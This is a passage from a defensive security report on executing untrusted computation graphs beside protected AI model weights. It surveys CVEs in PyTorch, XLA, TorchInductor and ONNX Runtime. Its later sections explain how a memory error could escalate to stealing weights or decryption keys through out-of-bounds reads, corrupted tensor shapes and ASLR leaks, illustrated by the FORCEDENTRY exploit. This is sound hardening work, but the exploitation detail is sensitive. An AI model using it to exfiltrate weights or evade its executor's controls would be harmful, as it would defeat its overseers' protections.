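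This design gives an attacker an opportunity that XLA mostly avoids. If TorchInductor copies a name or setting from the graph into the generated source code without quoting it correctly, that text could become part of the program and run as Python or C++ in the process that holds the weights.

The commands that start the outside compilers carry a similar risk. In early 2026, an automated scanner at Red Hat, which maintains its own copy of PyTorch, filed two reports about them. Red Hat's *[BOT][Security] CWE-78 in cpp_builder.py:422-427*, from 31 January, concerns a function that packs compiled GPU code into an ordinary object file. It runs two standard tools, `ld` and `objcopy`. The code writes each command as one line of text and then splits it at the spaces:

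```
file name:   kernel.cubin --flag malicious.so
result:      three separate arguments instead of one file name
```

The report's rating of this as critical and its warning of arbitrary code execution look exaggerated. One of its sample attacks puts `; rm -rf /` in a kernel's name to delete files. The semicolon would start a new command only if the text went through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the code in the report doesn't use one. An attacker could add arguments to `ld` or `objcopy`, which can still be dangerous, but would first need to control a file name or kernel name. TorchInductor normally generates these names itself.

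Red Hat's *[BOT][Security] CWE-78 in compile_command.py:143,153*, from 3 February, concerns the equivalent command for AMD's GPUs. TorchInductor inserts file paths into it without quotation marks, so special characters in a path could start another command if a shell interprets the result. The report rates this high severity and again does not explain how an attacker would choose the path.

Red Hat's reports list both repairs as implemented, but only in Red Hat's copy. Neither report has a CVE number or a link to a confirmation by PyTorch's maintainers. A company should treat the reports as unconfirmed leads and check whether anything in a graph can influence those names.

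The reports confirm that TorchInductor needs to start other programs while it compiles. A sandbox around it has to let it start processes, write files and load newly generated machine code, and an attacker who has taken over a process wants these same permissions. This is a strong reason to compile in a separate environment that never holds the weights.

TorchInductor also saves its generated code and compiled libraries in a folder on disk and reuses them when it receives the same graph again. Anyone who can write to that folder can replace a library and wait for the executor to load it. If several researchers share an executor, each needs a separate cache, or the company has to switch caching off.

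### How graphs and tensors get into PyTorch

A researcher's graph would normally arrive as a .pt2 file. Besides the problem of its reported fallback to pickle, this format can also contain a graph that TorchInductor has compiled in advance. Loading such a package means loading a shared library from whoever made it, so an executor must accept only uncompiled graphs and compile them itself.

The company supplies the model's weights, but researchers may also need to send their own tensors, such as a vector to add to Z or the weights of a small classifier they trained elsewhere. PyTorch usually stores these in a checkpoint, a file that `torch.load` reads with pickle. Because pickle can run code, PyTorch has a restricted loader, which users select with `weights_only=True`. It accepts only a limited set of pickle instructions and is supposed to load tensors and little else.

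Security researchers have broken this loader twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, published in April 2025, describes remote code execution in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. The reporter notes in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted loader as safe, so careful users were relying on it.

Nine months later came OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-24747, with a severity of 8.8. This time the loader failed to check two things. Pickle has instructions for storing an entry in a dictionary (a table of names and values), and the loader let a file apply them to objects that were not dictionaries, which could corrupt the heap. It also failed to compare the number of entries that a tensor claimed to have with the data actually in the file:

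```
tensor header:   12 numbers, 48 bytes
data in file:     3 numbers, 12 bytes
missing:          9 numbers, 36 bytes
```

If the loader accepts the header without checking it, later code will treat 36 bytes of memory outside the tensor as part of it. This is the same kind of mistake as in TensorFlow's kernels, but it happens before the executor has processed any operations.

PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of 30 January 2026 but rated the technical impact as "total". Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One package is version 2.6.0, which has the fix for the 2025 flaw but not the 2026 one.

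An executor can avoid the whole problem by refusing checkpoints. A tensor needs only a data type, a shape and a sequence of numbers, and a short parser can verify that the three agree. The safetensors format works roughly like this.

### When a wrong answer becomes a memory error

A compiler miscompiles a program when it turns correct source code into incorrect machine code. A miscompiled neural network ordinarily gives wrong answers, but in an executor it can also expose memory, because the compiler optimises the bounds checks along with the rest of the code.

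Here is an invented example. A graph multiplies two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 65,535, and uses the result to look up an entry in a table of 12:

```
i = u × v
j = min(max(i, 0), 11)    clamp to entries 0 to 11
read table[j]
```

An optimiser looks for work it can skip. It may reason that the product of two non-negative numbers can't be negative, so `max(i, 0)` never changes anything:

```
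i = u × v
j = min(i, 11)
read table[j]
```

The reasoning is correct in ordinary arithmetic but not with signed 32-bit numbers. If u and v are both 65,535, the product is 4,294,836,225, which the computer stores as −131,071. The original code would have clamped this to 0, but the optimized code keeps it because it is less than 11, and reads from 524,284 bytes before the start of the table. Other values of u and v make it read from other addresses, up to 8 gigabytes away. The attacker can then get the data back as an ordinary output. A `scatter` with the same mistake would write out of bounds instead of reading.

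Reviewing the graph would not reveal this attack, because all the graph's operations are on the allowlist, its shapes are valid, and every index is harmless under StableHLO's rules. Attackers have exploited similar errors in web browsers, whose JavaScript compilers also translate untrusted programs into machine code and try to skip unnecessary checks.

The lower layers of the compiler don't provide a second check on indices. LLVM and MLIR generally treat an out-of-bounds `gather` or `scatter` as undefined behaviour. Kuderski (2023), in *[mlir][vector] Clarify OOB semantics for `gather` and `scatter`* made an exception only for entries that the program has explicitly switched off. In August 2026, a developer proposed preventing out-of-bounds accesses in these operations in TOSA, another MLIR operation set for neural networks. One reviewer, Warzyński (2026), in *[mlir] [TOSA] Prevent OoB accesses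 in gather/scatter (PR #213242)*, objected that this would hide the original mistake. This view is normal among compiler developers, who expect the layer above to supply valid indices. XLA therefore has to insert its clamp early, and every later pass has to preserve it.

A bug report about Amazon's Neuron accelerators may show generated code breaking the rules of the operation it implements. The GitHub user hugomano ran a JAX graph in which one index was deliberately out of range. JAX was supposed to ignore this index, and did so on a CPU. On Neuron, the chip attempted an out-of-bounds memory access, which the runtime detected before stopping the run. Judging by the logs, the access seems to have happened before the step that should have discarded the index. This is one user's diagnosis, and it concerns a different compiler back end.

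Unlike XLA, TorchInductor normally adds an assertion that stops the kernel if a computed index is out of range. This is better than clamping for honest researchers because they learn about the mistake. TorchInductor omits the assertion when it infers from its analysis of the possible values that the index must be valid. The safety of the generated code therefore depends on the same kind of reasoning as in the example.

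### What testers have found in the compilers

Testers usually look for miscompilations by running a graph twice, once compiled and once operation by operation, and comparing the results. Small differences are normal because a compiler may add numbers in a different order, so testers have to decide how large a difference counts as a bug.

The GitHub user shaoyuyoung obtained 14 CVE numbers for compiler bugs in 2025. One list that shaoyuyoung published in 2025 describes five of them, numbered between CVE-2025-46148 and CVE-2025-46153. A second list from the same year describes the other nine, between CVE-2025-55551 and CVE-2025-55560. Sorted by effect, they look like this:

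| Effect | TorchInductor | XLA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results without any error | 6 | 1 |
| Error or failed compilation | 4 | 1 |
| Buffer overflow | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 2 |

The errors in the second row are of little use to someone trying to steal the weights. In one case TorchInductor generated Python code with an undefined name, and in another it failed with a syntax error. Both errors stop the run before it reaches the weights.

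The buffer overflows deserve more attention. One occurred when a user compiled `torch.nn.Fold`, an operation that reassembles an image from overlapping patches (CVE-2025-46149). The other required a particular combination of a convolution, an activation function and a matrix-vector product (CVE-2025-55558). PyTorch's developers have fixed both, the first in version 2.7.0. shaoyuyoung lists only denial of service as the impact of the second, and the impact listed for `Fold` is the same. Readers can't tell from either description whether the generated code wrote outside its memory or a check stopped it first. A company would have to reproduce both overflows to find out.

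Two other entries, for `FractionalMaxPool2d` and the dropout operations, are described as letting a remote attacker execute arbitrary code, but shaoyuyoung classifies both flaws as incorrect calculations and doesn't explain how either could lead to code execution. Anyone who counts CVEs by their descriptions would record two code-execution flaws that probably don't exist.

Compiled code gave incorrect answers for `bitwise_right_shift`, which operates on integers, and in CVE-2025-55554 the conversion of an infinite value to a 64-bit integer overflowed. A wrong integer that would do little harm as a pixel's brightness can point outside a tensor when used as an index, unless a check comes after the faulty calculation. An attacker who collects published compiler bugs would therefore look first for those that produce wrong integers.

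PyTorch's developers take such bugs seriously as bugs. According to shaoyuyoung, they gave eight of the 12 a high priority. But three of the 12 entries cite no fix and list version 2.8.0 as affected. The full title of the 2026 paper on fuzzing these compilers includes "suppressing known defects", which suggests that fuzzers keep finding bugs that developers already know about.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many miscompilations an attacker could exploit. A test that compares results can detect a wrong answer, but not whether the code read the wrong memory to produce it. AddressSanitizer, which Christou and colleagues used to sort TensorFlow's crashes, doesn't automatically cover code that a compiler generates at run time. The smaller number for XLA isn't evidence that XLA is safer, because one person chose where to look and both XLA entries point to TensorFlow's translation code.

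### The two compilers stage by stage

| Stage | XLA | TorchInductor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | StableHLO, with about 100 operations | An exported PyTorch graph, drawn from roughly 2,000 operators |
| Main danger in loading | Memory errors in a C++ parser | Pickle, or precompiled code in the package |
| Shapes | Normally fixed, and checked before compilation | Fixed by default, with optional variable dimensions |
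| Computed index out of range | Clamped or skipped | Assertion, unless TorchInductor considers it unnecessary |
| Optimiser | C++ | Mostly Python |
| Code generation | LLVM and Triton, mostly inside the process | Source code for outside compilers |
| Operations it doesn't compile | Nvidia's libraries and custom calls | Nvidia's libraries and PyTorch's handwritten kernels |
| Launch | A list of thunks | Usually a generated Python program |
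| Published compiler flaws | Nine, mostly crashes | Twelve CVEs, including two buffer overflows |

XLA looks like the better starting point. Its input language is small and has a written specification, and a company can block the most dangerous features, which are custom calls, unknown dimensions and transfers to the host. TorchInductor's Python code is less prone to memory errors, but it needs a Python interpreter, a C++ compiler and permission to start programs. A single quoting mistake could let an attacker run code without any memory error.

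Researchers could keep using PyTorch if the executor used XLA. OpenXLA's GPU overview lists PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow among the frameworks that can convert their programs to StableHLO. Researchers can run the conversion on their own machines, where its bugs can't reach the weights. The executor would still have to run XLA's optimiser on every graph, or accept machine code from a compiler that runs somewhere else.

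## ONNX Runtime as an executor for untrusted graphs

ONNX Runtime avoids many of the problems of XLA and TorchInductor because it normally calls prebuilt kernels, which a company can review and sign in advance.

ONNX Runtime has other advantages as an executor. The ONNX standard documents each of its roughly 200 operators, so a company can read what an operator is supposed to do before adding it to an allowlist. ONNX Runtime is a native library that programs in C, C# or Java can load, so the executor would not need Python at run time. Microsoft also uses it in Windows ML, the machine-learning component of Windows.

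### Who checks what

| Stage | What happens | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The file's bytes become a graph | Protocol Buffers checks the encoding; ONNX Runtime checks references to other files |
| Schema and shapes | Each operation's outputs get a type and a shape | The ONNX library for standard operators; ONNX Runtime for Microsoft's own |
| Graph rewriting | Some operations merge or disappear | Each rewriting pass checks what it relies on |
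| Assignment | Each operation goes to an execution provider, such as the CPU or CUDA one | The provider declares which operations it supports |
| Kernel calls | The native functions run | Each kernel, sometimes with code that several providers share |

If the small graph declares X as 2×5, the ONNX library's rule for MatMul should reject the graph during loading. But a graph may leave X's dimensions unspecified, and then only the MatMul kernel can detect the mismatch when the tensor arrives.

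### Flaws before any kernel runs

An ONNX file can keep large tensors in separate files and refer to them by path. According to Aikido's *onnxruntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal*, versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0 did not make sure that the path stayed inside the model's own folder. An invented example shows the effect:

```
model's folder:          /srv/graphs/run17/
path in the graph:       ../../keys/weights.key
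file that gets opened:   /srv/keys/weights.key
```

The graph could then return the file's contents as an ordinary tensor. Safety (2026), a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, notes that absolute paths also worked. Version 1.24.1 fixes the flaw. According to ONNX Runtime's release notes, version 1.24.3 changed the path check again for models loaded from memory, which is probably how an executor would load its graphs. The simplest protection is to refuse every graph that refers to an outside file.

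ONNX Runtime also has its own file format, .ort, with a separate loader. ONNX Runtime's *Harden ORT FlatBuffer model loader against malformed buffers* reports that this loader used to reserve memory according to the highest node number stated in the file and did not compare a tensor's declared shape with the amount of data stored for it. PyTorch's restricted checkpoint loader also failed to compare shape with data. An executor can avoid the .ort loader by refusing .ort files.

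The next stage, shape inference, is affected by CVE-2026-14647, an out-of-bounds read in the shape rules for convolution and pooling. The flaw is in the ONNX library, although the official description places it in "the component onnxruntime". The file named in that description, `onnx/defs/nn/old.cc`, belongs to ONNX. OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) lists the ONNX project's repository as the affected package, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, links to the issue and the fix in that repository.

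ONNX Runtime inherits such flaws because it contains a copy of the library and runs its shape rules while loading a graph. A company would have to check which ONNX version its build includes, since the flaw affects everything up to 1.21.x. An attacker can still reach the code in the file labeled "old", because each graph file specifies its operator set version and the attacker can choose an old one. Restricting the executor to a single version wouldn't have been enough here, because the fix also changed the current rules.

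Both severity scores are modest (2.1 out of 10 on the newer scale and 4.3 on the older one), but a public exploit exists.

Other recent flaws in the ONNX library matter less to an executor. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44512* describes a crash in a tool that converts models between operator-set versions, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63632* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read in the same tool. OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026) describes a flaw in the library's Python code for external data. An executor that loads graphs through the native library and never converts them should not run any of this code.

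Shape inference for Microsoft's own operators had a worse flaw. `EmbedLayerNormalization` prepares the input of some language models and has up to three outputs, numbered 0 to 2. If a graph declared only two and chose a particular setting, the shape code still wrote to the third:

```
outputs in the graph:        0, 1
output the code writes to:   2
```

That write corrupted whatever came after the list of outputs on the heap. According to ONNX Runtime's *Fix heap OOB write in EmbedLayerNormalizationShapeInference*, the corruption was silent in release builds, and an attacker could exploit it by arranging the heap so that something useful to them came after the list. The write happened during loading, so an executor that loaded a graph only to check its operations against the allowlist would already have been exposed. The allowlist check therefore needs its own small parser here too.

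The bugs reported in graph rewriting have been less serious. One pass merges Relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with Clip, which limits numbers to a range. If the graph gave an empty tensor as the lower limit, the pass followed a null pointer and crashed the process. Aikido lists versions 1.23.0 to 1.24.0 as affected, and ONNX Runtime's *pypi onnxruntime 1.24.1* includes the fix.

A mistake in graph rewriting is less dangerous in ONNX Runtime than in XLA or TorchInductor. Those compilers can optimise away a bounds check, whereas ONNX Runtime's kernels are already compiled and keep whatever checks their authors wrote. The host program can also turn off most of the rewriting, though the graph then runs somewhat more slowly.

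### Heap memory as an ordinary output

`ArrayFeatureExtractor` picks columns from a table. It compared each column number with the width of the table but didn't check whether the number was negative:

```
before:   reject if index >= width
after:    reject if index < 0  or  index >= width
```

The example in ONNX Runtime's *Fix out-of-bounds read vulnerability in ArrayFeatureExtractor* uses a table of ten rows, each with one 8-byte number, and a column index of −10. For row 0, the operator reads the entry ten places before the start of the table, for row 1 the entry nine places before it, and so on. It outputs the 80 bytes of heap memory just before the table. Changing the index changes which part of the heap it reads.

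Version 1.24.2 fixes the bug. Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026) lists versions 0.1.4 to 1.24.1 as affected, so the bug seems to have been there almost from the start. TensorFlow's developers had added the same missing half of a comparison to `EditDistance` four years earlier.

`Col2Im`, which assembles an image from a list of blocks, leaked memory through a wrong size. It calculated the size of its output from the requested image dimensions and did not check that the input held enough data:

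```
input:                 4 numbers
requested image:       4 × 4 = 16 numbers
taken from the heap:   12 numbers
```

ONNX Runtime's *Validate Col2Im inputs to prevent heap over-read* reports that the 12 extra numbers changed from run to run. Neither attack needs to crash the process, take it over or make an unusual system call, because the executor returns the stolen data as a permitted output.

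### Checks that work on one chip and not another

`RoiAlign` crops regions from a batch of images, using a list of numbers that identify the image each region belongs to. It didn't check those numbers on either CPUs or GPUs. The release notes for version 1.24.3 list the flaw as fixed, but ONNX Runtime's *Fix RoiAlign heap out-of-bounds read via unchecked batch_indices* explains that the fix protected only the CPU. On a GPU, the list is in the GPU's own memory, where the checking code can't read it. Copying the list back for every run would have interfered with a technique for speeding up GPU work, so the developers postponed the GPU check.

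The missing GPU checks are a problem for an executor because frontier models run on accelerators, where an unchecked kernel reads from the memory that holds the weights. A company that relied on the release notes would have thought the flaw was fixed. By August 2026 the developers were adding checks for GPU tensors too, for example in *Validate GatherBlockQuantized CUDA indices bounds*.

Validation works better in shared code, where one fix can protect several providers. Pooling operations take a list of padding sizes, two for each dimension of the image. The old code didn't check the length of the list, so it read past the end of a short one. Most providers use the same function for this step, and according to ONNX Runtime's *Add missing rank/length validation to pooling operators*, one change protected seven of them, including those for CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. One pooling kernel had its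 own copy of the loop and needed a separate fix.

Some providers also pass the graph to other companies' software. TensorRT, Nvidia's program for speeding up trained models, has its own ONNX parser. In August 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, published advisories on two flaws in the parser. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes an overflow when data is copied into a fixed-size buffer. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) describes a write past the end of an array when a graph contains a `Slice` operation. Both flaws let an attacker run code if the victim opens a malicious file, and an executor for untrusted graphs has to open files from strangers. Nvidia learned of the first flaw on 15 April, 131 days before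 it was made public.

### Seventeen fixes that matter to an executor

ONNX Runtime's release notes and change descriptions from February to August 2026 contain at least 19 fixes for memory errors, crashes and unsafe file access. A hostile graph could have triggered the bugs behind 17 of them, since a graph can contain any bad tensor as a constant. The other two would not matter here, because one needs a malicious adapter file (a small set of extra weights) and the other needs an attacker who controls the options that a Python host program passes to the library.

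| Possible effect | Fixes | Affected code |
|---|---|---|
| Write outside an object | 2 | Shape inference for `EmbedLayerNormalization`; a copying function for gather operations |
| Read outside an object | 7 | `ArrayFeatureExtractor`, `Col2Im`, `RoiAlign`, pooling and three other kernels or groups of kernels |
| Out-of-bounds access, type not stated | 5 | `Resize`, `GatherBlockQuantized`, a classifier, sparse tensors, the .ort loader |
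| Access to outside files | 1 | External data |
| Crash | 2 | Relu and Clip merging; `GatherND` |

Twelve of the 17 are in kernels, and an allowlist for language models would exclude seven of those. Studying a chatbot doesn't require `RoiAlign`, the classifier in ONNX Runtime's *fix potential out of boundary issue when initializer a SVMClassifier*, or the older text operation in ONNX Runtime's *Validate conv bias shape in WordConvEmbedding to prevent OOB read*.

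The other five are harder to give up. Language models use gather operations to look up the vector for each token, and the copying function behind them could read and write out of bounds. ONNX Runtime's *Fix oob bias access for MatMulIntegerToFloat and DynamicQuantizeMatMul* corrects matrix multiplication with compressed weights, which read past the end of a bias that was too short. In the small graph, this would happen if b had three numbers. ONNX Runtime's *Fix out of bounds read issue in cross.entropy.cc* corrects the code for cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's error, which experiments with gradients need.

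The count is a minimum. Other fixes from 2026 address an out-of-bounds write in an attention kernel and unchecked positions in rotary embedding, which encodes each token's place in the text. The flaws in ONNX Runtime extend to operations central to language models, whereas TensorFlow's advisories never named the plain versions of its most popular kernels.

### What the maintainers promise

In May 2022, a change labelled "Microsoft mandatory file" added a security policy to ONNX Runtime's repository. The label suggests that the policy is a company-wide template rather than a set of rules about untrusted graphs.

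In practice the developers go further than that. When describing the 2026 flaws, they mention maliciously crafted models and leaked memory, and they treat both as reasons for a fix. TensorFlow's current policy would probably exclude most of these reports, because no benign model triggers the flaws. But Microsoft has not committed to this practice and could change it without telling anyone.

CVE-2026-14647 shows that the ONNX project had not achieved the memory safety it aims for in shape inference. The project's August 2026 assurance case describes its fuzzing as "early stage", though ONNX already has fuzz tests for the model loader, the checker and shape inference. A February 2026 draft lists the lack of built-in sandboxing as a known limitation of ONNX.

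A company that builds ONNX Runtime from source also has to set the compiler's security options itself. According to the version 1.19 release notes, as reproduced by Safety, Microsoft enables some of these options in its own releases but leaves them off by default for everyone else.

### Why the public record is short

ONNX Runtime's release notes list security fixes by change number, without CVE numbers, and Aikido labels its entries "Pre-CVE". A company that watched only CVE databases would have missed most or all of the 17 fixes, and might have concluded that ONNX Runtime was much safer than TensorFlow.

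Under TensorFlow's 2021 rules, all 17 would probably have received advisories. So would many ordinary crashes that Microsoft's developers may have fixed without mentioning security. Comparing only memory errors is fairer. The table lists 14 in seven months, while 59 of TensorFlow's advisory titles from 2021 and 24 from 2022 indicate memory corruption or disclosure. ONNX Runtime's count is lower than TensorFlow's at its peak but in the same range, and it comes from an incomplete list.

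Less searching for bugs explains much of the rest. Until recently, ONNX Runtime doesn't seem to have had the attention that a few research teams gave TensorFlow. A fuzzer that used AddressSanitizer and tried negative indices should have found the `ArrayFeatureExtractor` bug within minutes, yet the bug remained from version 0.1.4 into 2026. AI may be part of the reason ONNX Runtime now gets more attention. The report on `ArrayFeatureExtractor` includes an analysis by Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which also helped write several of the fixes.

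There is little evidence that ONNX Runtime's code is better than TensorFlow's. It contains the same kinds of mistakes (a missing sign check, a truncated integer, a list of the wrong length), and they occur at nearly every stage. Its smaller operator set does leave fewer places to make them. Fixes for such mistakes were still arriving in August, and a burst of discoveries usually means that more flaws remain.

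### How browsers run strangers' graphs

Browser makers already face a version of the executor's problem. WebNN, a draft web standard, lets a web page describe a neural network for the browser to run, so any site could send a hostile graph. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, can run these graphs with ONNX Runtime. According to WebNN Docs' *Browser Compatibility*, in December 2025 it did so only on recent versions of Windows 11 with a flag switched on. Most other systems used TensorFlow Lite or Apple's Core ML.

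Chromium's engineers do not rely on the runtime alone. A web page never gives ONNX Runtime a file, and its graph goes through several steps first:

1. The page builds the graph by calling a fixed set of functions, one for each operation.
2. The renderer, a sandboxed process that handles the page, sends a description of the graph to a separate service. Chromium's *WebNN* places this service in the GPU process, which does the browser's graphics work.
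3. The service builds a new graph for ONNX Runtime from the description.
4. ONNX Runtime runs the new graph inside the GPU process's sandbox, as the debugging instructions in WebNN Docs' *WebNN Flags in Chromium based Browsers* imply.

This design prevents the attacker from reaching the file parser or the external-data references. Chromium's source code also includes a fuzzer that sends generated graphs to the service.

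Fuzzing has found cases where the two programs interpret the same graph differently. In a discussion of one repair, Miao (2025), in *WebNN*, explains that ONNX Runtime cuts a name off at the first null character, an invisible character that marks the end of a text in C. Two inputs with different names can therefore become one:

```
name in the web page     name in ONNX Runtime
input\0a                 input
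input\0b                 input
```

ONNX Runtime rejected the duplicate, so the only result was an error. But if a company puts its own allowlist parser in front of the runtime, the same kind of disagreement could lead the parser to approve one graph and the runtime to execute another. Chromium's service now replaces null characters and adds a unique number to each name. Building a new graph from checked parts is safer than checking a file and then passing on the original bytes.

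Chromium also rejects some valid graphs because of bugs in lower-level software. In *WebNN*, Xu describes a large matrix multiplication that could keep the compiler for one family of AI chips running for up to a day. The engineers agreed to reject such graphs until the chips' software was fixed.

Some of the checks are moving into the standard. *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026) records an April 2026 meeting at which the working group at W3C, the web's standards body, discussed convolution and pooling sizes that overflow integers in some of the underlying programs. A first proposal would have capped the convolution window at 1,024 and its step size at 256, but the group postponed the decision after one member objected that some real image generators exceed those limits. The group did agree to require that a convolution's output channels divide evenly into groups, to prevent potential buffer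 overflows.

The `EmbedLayerNormalization` flaw in ONNX Runtime corrupted memory while a model was still loading. W3C's draft *Web Neural Network API* (2026) argues that an attack is possible only when a graph runs, because building the graph only constructs data, but the flaw shows that this does not hold for ONNX Runtime. The draft makes the browser responsible for bounds checking and suggests process isolation for data, such as weights, that must not change during a run.

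Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires engineers to treat a model like any other code in a memory-unsafe language. A model that processes complex untrusted data must run in a sandbox, and a trusted process must limit which operations an untrusted model can reach. The guidelines also recommend disabling custom operations and limiting the size of outputs. They cite Chromium's "rule of 2", under which code may have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. An executor built on ONNX Runtime would have the first two, and its access to the weights is effectively the third.

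Even with these precautions, Chrome has had serious WebNN flaws. FreeBSD's list of Chrome security fixes includes an integer overflow and two heap overflows in Chrome's web machine-learning code in 2026. OpenCVE's *Heap Buffer Overflow in Chrome WebNN on Windows* (2026) describes another heap overflow. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063* describes a flaw that might have let an attacker who already controlled the renderer escape the sandbox. None of the descriptions identifies ONNX Runtime as the cause, and some of the bugs may be in Chromium's own checking code. Attackers are also hard to confine in the GPU process because that process has to communicate with graphics drivers, as Chromium's *Why Graphics?* explains.

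Chromium's guidelines aim to stop a model from taking over the computer or leaking one site's data to another, but they accept that users can see the weights. If a hostile graph takes over Chrome's GPU process, the attacker still has to escape from the sandbox to reach the user's files. In an executor that keeps the weights in the same process as ONNX Runtime, an attacker who took over that process would already have access to the weights.

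## From one memory error to stolen weights

Most memory errors only crash the program. A wrong address usually points to memory that the operating system has not assigned to the process, so the system stops the process. To steal weights, an attacker needs the wrong address to point to assigned memory that holds something useful, and must then extract the contents or change them in a way that helps the attack. In `EditDistance`, the fuzzer's huge coordinate crashed TensorFlow, but it would probably have kept running with a coordinate of −3.

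### What a stray read gives

An out-of-bounds read can be enough to steal weights if the faulty kernel can address them, the attacker can choose the read's approximate offset, and the executor returns the result. ONNX Runtime's `ArrayFeatureExtractor` met the last two conditions. The first is hard to avoid, because a kernel that multiplies inputs by weights must be able to address both.

However, a graph can already copy W into an output without any bug, and data from a stray read counts against the same output limit. A stray read is more valuable for small secrets that a graph has no name for, such as another researcher's results or an encryption key. Suppose the company stores its weights encrypted, and the executor decrypts them when it starts:

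```
a trillion 16-bit weights:   2,000,000,000,000 bytes
a 256-bit key:                              32 bytes
```

An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from a storage server needs only the 32-byte key. Any output limit that lets researchers work will also let the key through. The safest arrangement is for a separate program to decrypt the weights, so that the executor never has the key.

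Erasing the key soon after use is less reliable. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) stole private keys from an Nvidia cryptography library that kept each key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, succeeding in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They could already read all of the GPU's memory, which is more access than a single stray read gives.

### What a stray write gives

A stray write can do more, because programs keep their own bookkeeping in the same memory as their data. For each tensor, the executor has a record of its shape and the address of its numbers. Here is an invented example with P from the small graph:

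```
before:   P has shape 2 × 4            8 numbers, starting at address 5,000
after:    P has shape 2,000,000 × 4    8,000,000 numbers, same start
```

If a stray write changes the shape in this record, every later operation on P can access memory far beyond its eight numbers. The bounds checks still pass, because they compare each index with the recorded shape. An attacker who can also change the recorded address can read and write anywhere in the process, using only operations on the allowlist.

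Programs also store the addresses of code, such as the next function to call. An attacker who overwrites one of these addresses may be able to make the processor run code of their choice. That code can bypass the allowlist, and also the output limit if the code that enforces it is in the same process.

Suppose the limit is one gigabyte a day for all researchers combined. Copying two terabytes of weights would then take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. An attacker who has switched off the limit and can send one gigabyte per second over the network would need 33 minutes. Only defences outside the executor, such as a firewall, could still stop the copy.

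### Why address randomisation helps less here

Operating systems and processors have defences that make this second step harder. As *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) explains, modern processors can block the execution of instructions stored in memory that a program can write to, so an attacker can't just put instructions into a tensor and run them. Attackers usually get around this by reusing pieces of the program's existing code, which requires knowing their addresses.

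Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides those addresses. It places code and data at random positions so that an attacker has difficulty finding the right pieces (*Oreo* (2024) gives a fuller description). The positions change each time a process starts. But the common form of ASLR moves only whole regions, such as a library or the heap, and leaves everything inside a region in the same order. One leaked address can therefore reveal a whole region:

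```
known distance of a function from the start of its library:       4,096
leaked address of that function:                              9,004,096
start of the library:                                         9,000,000
```

The attacker can look up the distance in their own copy of the same version, which is easy with open-source software. *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024), a paper on fuzzing, points out that leaking an address breaks no rule of the C language and does no damage by itself. Tools that detect only illegal memory accesses would therefore miss such a leak.

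*Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* concludes that ASLR for ordinary programs mainly protects against remote attackers with restricted access, such as someone who can only send a message. Groß (2020), of Google's Project Zero security research team, showed how an attacker who knows only the owner's phone number or email address can take over an iPhone through iMessage. One of the account's three parts is about a technique for breaking ASLR remotely.

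Someone who writes a graph can exploit a memory error much more easily than someone who sends a message. If one operation leaks an address, the next can add or subtract the distance to the target, so the attacker can use the leak within the same run. They also choose the size of every tensor and influence how long the executor keeps it, which helps put a useful object next to a faulty one. XLA fixes the positions of tensors within its main memory block when it compiles the graph, so an attacker with the same version, settings and hardware can probably learn the layout before submitting anything.

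Researchers can also submit many graphs and see the results of each. If the process keeps running between graphs, a memory address leaked by one graph is still correct for the next. Restarting the executor for every graph would remove this advantage but not the others, and it would require reloading terabytes of weights.

### A computer made of drawing commands

In one real attack, a skilled team went to great lengths to gain the ability to do arithmetic, which a graph's author has from the start. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates spyware, found the exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. It worked without the victim clicking on anything. Citizen Lab attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments, and believed that NSO had used it since at least February 2021.

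Beer and Groß (2021), also of Project Zero, explained how it worked. The attacker sent a PDF with a name ending in .gif. Apple's software ignored the name and guessed the format from the contents, so the file could reach more than 20 image decoders, probably with hundreds of thousands of lines of code between them. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing black-and-white scans.

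The bug was an integer overflow like those in TensorFlow. The decoder added up the number of symbols in a 32-bit integer, the total wrapped around to a small value, and the decoder reserved too little memory. It would then have written more than 32 gigabytes past the end of that memory and crashed, but the attackers had arranged the heap so that the first few writes changed the data controlling the loop and ended it early.

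Those writes also changed the recorded height of the page the decoder was drawing on. The decoder checked bounds against this height, so its drawing commands could now reach memory far outside the page. The invented change to P's shape has the same effect.

The attackers still had to calculate addresses, and JBIG2 has no scripting language. They used its commands for combining two areas of an image with logical operations such as AND and XOR. On single bits, XOR with 1 flips the bit and AND followed by a flip is a NAND gate, which is enough to build any digital circuit. FORCEDENTRY used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. That computer searched memory and ran the first steps of the escape from the phone's sandbox.

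Beer and Groß called FORCEDENTRY "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen" and compared it with the work of a handful of nation states. It suggests that even simple logical operations can be enough to build an exploit once a bug has removed the bounds on memory access. StableHLO and ONNX include addition, comparison and loops as standard operations, and an allowlist strict enough to exclude them would leave researchers with very little.

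### Memory errors on the accelerator

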